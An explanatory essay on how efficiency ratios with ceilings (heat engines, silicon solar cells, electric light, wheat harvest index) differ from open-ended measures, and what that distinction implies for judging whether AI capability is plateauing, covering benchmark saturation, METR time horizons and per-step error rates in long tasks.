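# Efficiency ratios with ceilings and open-ended performance measures: what each can show about a plateau in AI

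## What separates a ratio with a ceiling from an open-ended measure?

A heat engine, such as a power station's steam turbine or a petrol car's engine, turns heat into work. Engineers describe its performance by its efficiency, which is the fraction of the incoming heat that becomes useful work, and its power output, which is the work it delivers each second. Efficiency has a highest possible value, but power output does not. Measures of artificial intelligence (AI) divide in the same way, and part of the dispute over whether AI is levelling off comes from confusing the two kinds.

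The limit on efficiency follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which some heat must always escape to the surroundings. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 how much of the heat even a perfect engine has to lose:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Th is the temperature of the engine's hot side, and Tc is the temperature of its cold side, where the waste heat goes. Both are measured from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, in kelvins (roughly the Celsius temperature plus 273). The OpenStax textbook chapter *Carnot's Perfect Heat Engine* calculates the limit for a nuclear power station with water at 300°C on the hot side and condensing steam at 27°C on the cold side. Those temperatures are 573 and 300 kelvins, so the limit is 1 − 300/573, or 0.476. No engine working between them can turn more than 47.6% of its heat into work, and a typical real station turns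 about 35%.

Suppose the reactor at the same station supplies 3,000 megawatts of heat. At 35% efficiency, the turbines deliver 1,050 megawatts of power. Flawless turbines would deliver 1,428, so better efficiency could add at most about a third. A second reactor of the same design doubles the output without any gain in efficiency, and ten reactors multiply it by ten. Fuel, money and cooling water will eventually limit the number of reactors, but Carnot's formula does not. Carnot's ideal engine reaches the highest possible efficiency but, according to OpenStax, has zero power, so it can't run anything.

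A *bounded measure* is a measure that cannot pass a fixed value, however much the technology improves. Engine efficiency is a kind of bounded measure called an *efficiency ratio*, which is the result achieved divided by the best result achievable. The ratio depends on what is chosen as the best achievable result. The nuclear station's ratio is 35% if its work is divided by all the heat supplied, and about 74% if its work is divided by the work that a Carnot engine would get from the same heat. Some bounded measures are not ratios, and some have a floor instead of a ceiling. For example, the temperature of a gas in a refrigerator cannot fall below absolute zero.

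An *open-ended measure* is one whose definition sets no highest value, such as power output, the speed of an aircraft, or the number of cars a factory makes in a year. The world may still limit how high the value can go.

*Saturation* is the flattening of a measure because it is near its ceiling, while a *plateau* is a lasting slowdown in the technology itself. If turbine makers working at the temperatures above went from 44% to 46% to 47% efficiency, their efficiency curve would be saturating. To find out whether turbines had reached a plateau, one would also have to look at their size, their cost and how hot they can run.

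### Where ceilings come from

A measure can owe its ceiling to any of four things:

- its definition: the share of homes with electricity cannot pass 100%, because there are no more homes to count;
- a physical law: Carnot's formula holds every engine between 573 and 300 kelvins to 47.6%;
- the task: once a player plays a board game perfectly, there is no better play left to find;
- the measuring instrument: an exam that runs out of hard questions cannot show which of two excellent students is better.

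One measure can have several ceilings at once. Engine efficiency can't exceed 100% by definition, and Carnot's formula sets a limit well below that, which depends on temperature. Heating the hot side to 600°C (873 kelvins) raises the limit from 47.6% to about 66%. Power stations that burn coal, oil or gas have hotter boilers than nuclear stations, so they are more efficient in practice, at roughly 42% against 35% according to OpenStax. When efficiency flattens, then, the cause may be a limit that hotter steam would raise.

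### The vocabulary of AI measurement

A *model* is the program that training produces. It is a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts on example data until the program gives useful outputs. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this adjustment takes. *Loss* is the model's prediction error, so lower is better. A language model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the word that came next. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmark scores run from 0 to 100%. An *agent* is a model joined to software that lets it act. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the evaluation nonprofit METR, calls this software a "scaffold" that gives the model tools and manages its steps through a task.

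Researchers usually call a measure a metric. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that assigns a number to one evaluation criterion, and warns that evaluators may confuse the criterion with the function. The risk is small for engines, because everybody knows that efficiency and power are different properties, but it is larger for AI, because people who want to know how capable a model is tend to use whichever number is available.

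*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI counterpart to the engine example. Two software engineers both use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct, so her measure can't exceed 100%. The second wants the agent to take on the longest task it can finish at a tolerable error rate, a measure with no ceiling because tasks can always be longer. Both measures are valid, but as agents improve, the first engineer will see less and less difference between the most expensive agents and cheaper ones, while the second will keep seeing gains.

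### Ceilings inside open-ended measures

A ceiling set by a measure's definition is easy to spot by reading the definition, but a measure that looks open-ended can still have a ceiling set by the task or the instrument.

The Elo rating, which chess players use, is an open-ended measure. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and the scale has no defined maximum. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied it to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, and rated them by having them play one another. Once a model had enough compute to play better than random, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for each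 tenfold increase in training compute, until it levelled off because the models had reached perfect play.

Jones could tell that the flat stretch meant perfect play only because the best models matched MoHex, an existing program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Without that comparison, the same flat line could equally have come from a training method that had got stuck. Results across board sizes support the same conclusion, since ratings stopped rising early on the small boards while the same method kept improving on the large ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, a difference of more than 100,000-fold between the smallest board and the largest. For games such as chess and Go, the height of the ceiling is unknown because there is no perfect player to compare against.

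However, games against a perfect opponent don't measure every program's strength reliably. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) includes ratings of Connect Four programs based only on games against a perfect solver. Those ratings are accurate for programs close to the solver's level but unreliable for programs far below it, presumably because it is hard to tell how weak a program is when it loses nearly every game.

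METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The definition sets no maximum length, but METR has to estimate the figure from a finite suite of tasks, and the suite's ceiling has become a practical problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite.

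The task suite also caused problems before it reached its limit. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier ones moved less. METR links this to the saturation of the tasks, which makes the results depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's next round of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a suite with a higher ceiling but kept the same definition of the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

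Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they call an ordinary benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are also approaching the highest level observed. If the scores are only indistinguishable, they call the benchmark stagnated, which may reflect a noisy test, an insensitive one, or a real limit in current models. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because their numerical index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark with the top five models clustered at 40% could therefore be rated highly saturated with more than half the test unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against treating such a cluster as a sign that models have solved the task.

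### Linear and logarithmic axes

The same series can look flat or steep depending on whether its axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so 10 to 20 is as far as 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. Growth by a constant ratio like this is called exponential growth. On a linear axis, the quantity is at 32 after five years, about 3% of the chart's height, and the last year covers half the height, so almost nothing seems to happen until the final years. On a logarithmic axis, the same growth is a straight line because each doubling is a step of the same size.

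A logarithmic axis can also make steady progress look as if it is slowing. If a quantity grows from 100 to 1,000 by gaining 100 every year, its plot is a straight line on a linear axis but flattens on a logarithmic one, because the first gain doubles the quantity and the last adds only 11%.

The horizontal axis matters just as much in AI, where charts often show training compute along the bottom. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in compute form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis running from 1 unit to 1,000, the rating climbs 1,000 points in the first tenth of the chart's width and only 500 in the rest. The curve flattens this way even without any limit from perfect play. A score that cannot pass 100%, however, will flatten near the top on either kind of axis.

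### Two errors

A benchmark near its ceiling provides very little evidence about the pace of AI progress, so it is a mistake to read saturation as a plateau. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 85%, then to 94% and 97%, in successive years. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 3, but the last gain could not have been more than 6 points however good the new model was. These scores therefore don't show whether progress has slowed or continued at full speed.

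Growth in an open-ended measure is real evidence that whatever it covers has not plateaued so far, but it is much weaker evidence about what comes next. Reading it as proof that there is no plateau is therefore the opposite error. This uncertainty about the future is part of why METR does not fit its data with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

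Growth with a distant ceiling is hard to distinguish from growth without one in early data. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and roughly double in each period. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow logistic curves that level off at 10,000 and 1,000. After five periods they reach 32.0, 31.9 and 31.0. After ten they reach 1,024, 929 and 506. Someone with data from only the first five periods would have to detect a 3% difference to distinguish even the curve with the lower ceiling from the one without a ceiling, and METR's correction in March moved some of its estimates by several times that.

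An open-ended measure can also rise for one kind of work and lag for another. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result cannot establish a plateau in judgment, because models could get much better at designing evaluations before they produced one that the staff considered useful.

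## What happened to total output when engineering efficiencies neared their limits?

A technology's output can keep growing long after its efficiency has almost stopped improving, because efficiency is only one of the two factors that make it up:

output = input × efficiency

The nuclear station described earlier turns 3,000 megawatts of heat into 1,050 megawatts of power at 35% efficiency. When two quantities are multiplied, the growth rate of their product is roughly the sum of their own growth rates, as long as both rates are small. If power companies supply 5% more heat in a year and raise efficiency by 1% (from 35% to 35.35%), power rises by about 6%. If efficiency then stops improving but heat keeps growing by 5% a year, power still rises by 5% a year.

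A ceiling also limits how much efficiency gains can add to output. If today's efficiency is a fraction η, raising it could multiply output by at most 1/η, which would require reaching 100%. Where physics sets a lower ceiling, ηmax, the maximum factor is ηmax/η.

The best silicon solar cell turns 28.29% of the light that falls on it into electricity. Under the standard test light of 1,000 watts per square metre, a square metre of such cells delivers 283 watts. The physical limit for silicon is about 29.4%, or 294 watts, so higher efficiency could raise that output by only about 4%, although converting all the light would multiply it by 3.5. Adding a second square metre of the same cells doubles the total output.

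This is only an accounting split, and the two factors aren't independent. A more efficient engine makes work cheaper, so people buy more engines and may burn more fuel in total, as the economist William Stanley Jevons argued about coal in 1865. Some of the growth counted as input would therefore not have happened without the efficiency gains. The arithmetic is still a good place to start, because it sets a firm upper limit on the direct contribution of efficiency.

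### Heat engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. It delivered about 4 kilowatts and turned roughly 0.5% of the coal's heat into work. Much of the heat was lost because the cold water used to condense the steam also chilled the cylinder on every stroke. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines, on sale from 1776, reached roughly 3%.

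The most efficient heat engines are combined-cycle power plants, in which the exhaust of a gas turbine raises steam for a second turbine. One of the best, Keadby 2 in England, produces about 890 megawatts and has reached about 64% efficiency. If the hottest gas in such a plant is at 1,600°C, Carnot's formula gives a limit of about 84%. Real plants cannot get very close to that limit, partly because most of the heat enters at lower temperatures.

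Between the Dudley engine and Keadby 2, the output of a single installation grew about 220,000-fold. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 130, and heat input rose by a factor of about 1,700. If every tenfold increase counts equally, efficiency contributed about two-fifths of the growth. It can't contribute that much again, because from 64% it can rise only by a factor of 1.3 before reaching the Carnot limit, and by a factor of less than 1.6 even if it could reach 100%.

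Total output kept growing. The efficiency of the best combined-cycle plants rose from about 58% around 2000 to about 64% in 2024, a relative gain of about a tenth. Over the same years, the world's gas-fired electricity generation rose from under 3,000 terawatt-hours a year to nearly 7,000. The average plant probably improved more than the best one, as utilities closed old plants, but its efficiency did not come close to doubling. Most of the increase in output came from building more plants and burning more gas. If gas-fired generation stops growing, fuel prices, climate policy and competition from solar power are all more likely causes than turbine efficiency.

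### Where the solar ceiling comes from

Silicon cells are a better documented case, and they are much closer to their limit than turbines are. Polman, Knight and colleagues explain the main losses in their 2016 review, *Photovoltaic materials*. A photon, or packet of light, can free an electron in the cell only if it carries a minimum energy, called the material's band gap. Photons with less energy pass through unused, and those with more lose the surplus as heat. These two losses alone leave about 45% of the sunlight's power for materials with a band gap like silicon's.

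The cell must also give off some light of its own, and it can't run at its full voltage and full current at once. William Shockley and Hans Queisser included these losses in a 1961 calculation. For a cell with a single light-absorbing material (a single-junction cell), the Shockley–Queisser limit is 33.7% at the best possible band gap and 33.3% for silicon.

Shockley and Queisser left out a further loss in silicon, called Auger recombination, in which a freed electron sometimes passes its energy to another charge in the material instead of delivering it to the circuit. Polman and colleagues include this loss and give a limit of 29.4%. This calculated limit depends on how well physicists have modelled the recombination, but it seems fairly secure. Kostylyov, Sachenko and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and optimization of high-efficiency crystalline silicon solar cells*, found that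 many groups had calculated limits within a few tenths of a percentage point of 29.5%.

### Records close to the limit

The record efficiency for silicon solar cells has risen unevenly toward its ceiling. It rose from 25.0% in 1998 to only 25.6% in 2016, when Polman and colleagues published their review, and then to 28.29% over the next ten years. An observer in 2016 could easily have concluded from the slow progress that silicon was saturating. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reported the latest record in September, set by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi and confirmed by a German institute.

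Kostylyov and colleagues also concluded too much from a small recent gain. They noted that a cell at 26.81% had beaten the previous record by only 0.1 percentage points, and took this as a sign that silicon was approaching its practical limit. But they had already heard of a further jump to 27.3%, and the record has since risen by another percentage point. The practical limit may be real, but small gains were poor evidence of where it lay. The calculated ceiling is a better guide because it shows how much room remains, regardless of the recent pace.

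Crystalline silicon solar cells now have very little room left to gain efficiency. Global Times' *28.29%! LONGi sets a new world record for crystalline silicon cell efficiency* reports that LONGi set three records in 2026, at 28.04%, 28.13% and 28.29%, and puts the last at 96.2% of the theoretical limit. The first and last differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, and a change in test conditions can matter as much this close to the limit. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists the record in the July 2026 edition of the standard efficiency tables as 28.1% when a mask shades the edges of the cell, and as 27.8% for a different LONGi cell measured without a mask.

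### Solar cost and capacity

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out how much of the fall in the cost of solar panels came from efficiency. A module is a finished panel of connected cells. Its power is the strength of the sunlight times its area times its efficiency, and its cost per watt is the cost of making it divided by that power. Higher efficiency therefore spreads the same silicon, glass and labour over more watts. Kavlak and colleagues collected typical values for three years:

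| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Factory output per year | 1 MW | 13.3 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Thickness of the silicon wafer | 0.50 mm | 0.30 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Share of the silicon ingot that ends up in wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Share of production free of faults | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 and cost fell by a factor of 7.1. Counting each halving of cost equally, efficiency accounts for about a quarter of the fall. Between 2001 and 2012, efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.17 while cost fell by a factor of 3.8, so efficiency's share of the fall dropped to about an eighth. Yet cost fell faster in the second period, by about 11% a year against 9% in the first, because other factors more than made up for the smaller efficiency gains.

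Kavlak and colleagues divide up the fall in PV costs more carefully, allowing for many things changing at once. They find that efficiency contributed almost 25% of the fall over the whole period, more than any other single variable in their model. Its importance faded with time in their analysis too. According to Greentech Media's article on the study, *Why PV costs have fallen so far and will fall further*, efficiency was the biggest of these causes up to 2001, and the growth of factories was the biggest over the following decade.

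Large factories make modules more cheaply because the costs of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment grow more slowly than production. In the model, each doubling of a factory's size lowers these costs by about 17% per module. Kavlak and colleagues took that figure from a single 1997 source and held it fixed for all three years, so the contribution of scale is less certain than that of efficiency, which they could look up.

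Some of the factors that took over from efficiency also have ceilings. With 95% of production free of faults, perfect manufacturing would raise output by only about 5%. With 45% of the ingot ending up in wafers, using all of it would multiply wafer output by 2.2 at most. Factory size has no built-in maximum, though a factory can become too big for its market. Whether other factors can keep replacing efficiency as a source of growth depends partly on how many of them are bounded too.

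Total production depends even less on efficiency. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) estimates that world production of solar cells, measured in watts, grew by 29.6% a year between 2014 and 2025, or about 17-fold in total. The typical module of 2012 had an efficiency of 15.2%, and the best full-sized silicon module in the July 2026 tables reaches 26.4%. Even if every module made in 2025 had matched that record, higher efficiency would have increased production by a factor of only 1.7. The remaining factor of ten would still have come from making a larger area of panels.

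By Jäger-Waldau's count, the world had about 2.95 terawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025. IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) gives a similar total, up from about 2.28 terawatts a year earlier. Annual installations grew by about 15%. At that pace, they take a little over three months to rise by 4%, which is the most that silicon's efficiency can still improve.

### A slowdown with other causes

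Annual solar installations have kept growing, but more slowly each year. IEA-PVPS reports growth of 93% in 2023, about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Jäger-Waldau reports that industry forecasts for manufacturing in 2026 range from no growth to a 16% decline. Silicon cells are also within 4% of their efficiency limit, but these figures don't show that the limit caused the slowdown.

Jäger-Waldau attributes the solar forecasts to a pullback in China and less generous renewable energy policies in a growing number of countries. Factories had a nominal capacity of 1,584 gigawatts of cells in 2025 and made about 878, so production was not short of capacity. Some of the unused lines are old and no longer competitive, but suppliers still offered far more panels than the market could take. These causes don't depend on whether the record cell efficiency is 28% or 29%, so the forecasts don't show that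 nearing the efficiency limit slows total output.

Investment in solar systems fell by 11.5% in 2025 while installations rose by 15%, so each dollar bought about 30% more capacity than in 2024. The efficiency of record cells rose by far less. Jäger-Waldau attributes the lower module prices to oversupply, so part of the gain could reverse, since manufacturers cannot sell at a loss forever. A one-year fall in price is therefore weaker evidence of technical progress than Kavlak's figures, which track what modules cost to make.

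### A new design has a new ceiling

The 29.4% limit applies only to single-junction silicon cells. A tandem cell adds a second light-absorbing material on top of the silicon, usually a crystal called a perovskite, which captures more of the energy in high-energy photons and lets the other photons through to the silicon. In July, LONGi (2026) announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, above the limit for any single-junction cell, and put the limit for the design at up to 43%. Efficiency could therefore still rise by a factor of up to 1.2, compared with 1.04 for single-junction silicon cells.

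Laboratory records of this kind are higher than the efficiencies of products. pv magazine lists earlier tandem records of 35.2% for a cell of one square centimetre, 34.3% for a cell of 261 square centimetres and 29.4% for a module of 1.7 square metres, so efficiency drops as the device gets bigger. Even the module happens to match the calculated limit for a silicon cell. A forecaster who treated 29.4% as the end of progress in solar efficiency would have been right about the limit for silicon cells but would have missed the gains from tandem cells.

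Higher efficiency would still be worth having. Polman and colleagues point out that items such as mounting structures, wiring and installation labour typically make up half the cost of solar electricity, and that a more efficient panel needs less of them for the same power. The cost of these items matters more as panels get cheaper.

### Electric light

The equivalent measure for a lamp is lumens per watt. A lumen is a unit of light weighted by how sensitive the human eye is to each colour. The highest possible value is 683 lumens per watt, for pure green light, which is unsuitable for ordinary lighting. For light that people would accept as white, the limit is roughly 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how accurately it has to show colours.

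The ordinary filament bulb stopped improving far below those values. It gave about 12 lumens per watt in 1920 and about 14 in 1990. Its tungsten filament makes light by glowing hot, and at any temperature tungsten can survive, most of the energy comes out as invisible infrared. The nearly flat figures over those seventy years accurately described that design, but electricity became cheaper over the same period and fluorescent tubes gave several times as much light per watt. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) later replaced both kinds of lamp, and good LED lamps now give between 100 and 200 lumens per watt.

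*Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) estimates that between 1800 and 2000, the price of artificial light in the United Kingdom fell to less than a three-thousandth of its original level, and total use grew 25,000-fold. Efficiency contributed more to these changes than it did to those in solar power. A candle gives roughly 0.1 lumens per watt. A plain filament bulb is more than 100 times as efficient, and a fluorescent tube is several hundred times as efficient.

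This makes lighting a harder case for the view that ceilings never matter. An LED lamp at 200 lumens per watt can improve by a factor of less than two. After that, light can become much cheaper only if electricity or lamps do, and neither price is likely to fall by another factor of three thousand. Growth in the use of light may well slow over the coming decades. That might also happen because people have enough light, and it will be hard to tell from total use alone which explanation is right.

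### Wheat

In wheat, unlike solar power, a ratio supplied most of the gain in one important part of the record. The harvest index is the share of a plant's mass above the ground that is grain. A field's yield is then another product:

grain per hectare = plant mass per hectare × harvest index

The harvest index can't reach 100%, because a plant needs leaves to capture light and a stem to hold up the ear. For *Genetic improvements in winter wheat yields since 1900 and associated physiological changes* (1980), Austin and colleagues grew old and new British varieties side by side. The newest yielded about 40% more than the oldest. Their harvest index was about 50%, against about 35% for the oldest, while the total mass of the plants had hardly changed. So the higher index accounted for nearly all of the gain in yield. They thought that breeders could raise the index to about 60%, which would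 increase yield by about another 20%, and that any gain beyond this would need bigger plants.

British wheat yields doubled from about 4 tonnes per hectare around 1970 to about 8 in the late 1990s, helped by fertiliser and pesticides as well as breeding, and have stayed at about 8 since. French yields have been flat at about 7 tonnes since the mid-1990s. Farmers could not easily add land to make up for flat yields, the way a solar manufacturer can add panels to make up for flat efficiency. The world's wheat area has stayed between roughly 200 and 240 million hectares since 1961.

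In *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, Brisson and colleagues (2010) found that French wheat yields had levelled off even though new varieties were still improving at about the old rate. From about 1990, a warmer climate had cancelled much of the gain, through heat while the grain was filling and drought while the stems were growing. Growers had also contributed by planting fewer legumes between wheat crops and using somewhat less nitrogen fertiliser. This suggests that the harvest index was not the cause, although it had been the main source of genetic gain and yields levelled off within about two decades of Austin and colleagues calculating its limit.

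Continued improvement in varieties is a serious difficulty for the harvest-index explanation, because if breeders had had no more gains to make, yields should have flattened in variety trials as well as on farms. Breeders seem to have achieved part of the further gain by increasing plant mass, as Austin and colleagues said they would have to. The ceiling may still have contributed to the flattening on farms by removing the easiest source of improvement, so that gains from breeding no longer exceeded losses from bad weather and thriftier farming. The national yield figures can't show how much it contributed.

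World yields don't show the same plateau. They rose from about 1.1 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to 2.7 in 2000 and around 3.6 in 2023. Yields in many countries are still far below those in Britain and France, and can be raised with better varieties, fertiliser and irrigation already used elsewhere.

### When a saturating ratio foretells slower output

The cases suggest that when an efficiency ratio nears its ceiling, output growth slows sharply only if gains in the ratio were the main source of growth and no other factor takes over. If output grows by 6% a year and efficiency gains contribute one percentage point, growth falls to 5% once those gains stop. If they contribute five points, it falls to 1%, unless something else speeds up.

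Checking the first condition requires figures for the other factors as well as the ratio. British wheat breeding met the condition. Solar cost didn't meet it even in 1980–2001, when efficiency was the largest single cause of the fall in cost but accounted for only about a quarter of it.

The second condition is harder to assess because it concerns the future of something other than the ratio. In 2001, a typical solar module had an efficiency of 13%, but an observer could not have predicted from that figure that factories were about to become 75 times larger.

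## How can one improvement flatten on one scale and keep growing on another?

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but other measures of the same performance can rise without limit. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right with probability p. Its error rate, 1 − p, cannot fall below zero. Its odds, p/(1 − p), are the number of successes for each failure and have no upper limit. The number of *nines* has no upper limit either. Engineers use this measure for systems that must rarely fail, counting 99% as two nines and 99.9% as three. The formula −log10(1 − p) gives the number of nines, including fractional values, so 95% is 1.3 nines.

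The last column of this table shows how many steps the agent can take before the chance that it has made a mistake reaches 50%.

| Success rate per step (p) | Error rate | Odds | Nines | Steps at 50% overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | about 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 2 | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 3 | about 693 |

If each step succeeds independently of the others, the chance that n steps all succeed is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this equal to the overall success rate q and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

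n = ln q / ln p

When p is close to 1, ln p is very nearly −(1 − p), so:

n ≈ −ln q / (1 − p)

At q = 50%, −ln q is 0.693, so the number of steps is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the number of steps by about ten. The first such cut in the table raises p by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9, but both multiply the number of steps by about the same factor.

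Any one of the five columns is enough to work out the others, so switching columns can't reveal whether progress has slowed. It only changes which improvements count as equal, and the right choice depends on what the success rate is for. If an electrical transformer goes from 99% to 99.9% efficiency, the improvement is tiny for the customer who buys the power, because the transformer delivers only 0.9% more of it. The improvement is large for the engineer who has to cool the transformer, because it gives off a tenth as much heat.

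### Small gains per step and long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make AI progress look slower than it is. Suppose the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success starts at one and doubles every year. The model would need an accuracy per step of 50% at the start, then 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99% over the next six years. On a benchmark of single steps, its yearly gain would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 1, while the number of steps it could complete would grow from 1 to 64.

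The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, then ran experiments to see how real models behave. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

In one experiment, language models received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so a lack of either could not explain a failure.

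The main experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns; 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking.

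Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' record of their own earlier answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when they added errors to the record, and more errors caused a larger drop. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

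Increasing model size alone did not stop self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they used "thinking", which means working through a problem in writing before answering, and their performance stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

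If accuracy falls as the task goes on, no single p fits the formula. The chance of completing n steps is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of getting that step right *given that all the earlier ones were right*. Using the first-turn accuracy for every step makes the predicted length too long.

An estimate of how many steps a model can complete without an error can be too low if it uses the average accuracy over whole runs, because errors that cause further errors come in clusters. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total, for an average accuracy of 99% per step. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs have none. If every run with errors has ten of them, 90 runs have none.

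Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, cannot shorten a run that ends at its first mistake. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after an early mistake. The mistake-free run gets shorter because accuracy drops even when all the earlier steps are correct.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the quantity used in the corrected formula. Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps, and Serval recorded when each part of the work first went wrong. The model made no errors counting records in 8,000 steps. Its rate of first errors in spotting repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. At the lower rate, half of runs would still be free of such errors after about 365 steps. With the increase, that falls to about 228 steps. Part of the increase came from the test's design, because repeats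 with the longest gaps could only appear late.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn, with thinking, at 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. According to the formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5's length was about 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These accuracies are rough estimates, since a model could add many of the numbers at once instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues also warn that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

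### Repairing mistakes

The formula changes again if an agent can repair its mistakes. If it catches a share r of its errors before they do harm, the error rate that counts is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the length becomes:

n ≈ −ln q / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. The share of errors repaired is also capped at 100%, and the last few points have a large effect. Raising it from 90% to 99% lets the agent complete tasks another ten times longer at the same success rate.

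*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models do not reliably correct their errors without outside help. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly at first and then corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model started at 94% and corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its few errors were harder to fix. But after correction, about 5% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

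Outside information can help a lot. When Serval raised the ledger's record count by ten partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20.

Another way to catch errors is to do each step several times and take the majority answer. If three attempts are each right 99% of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which raises the length at 50% success from 69 steps to over 2,300. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of this technique, which made models reliable at exact arithmetic on large numbers. Its main experiment was a chain of 196 dependent tool calls, in which 99% accuracy per step would give only a 14% chance of success. However, voting can't help when the attempts all make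 the same mistake, and Sinha and colleagues gained very little from it in their running-total task.

Repairs also take time. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a run may be long because the agent kept failing rather than because the task was hard.

### A half-life for AI agents

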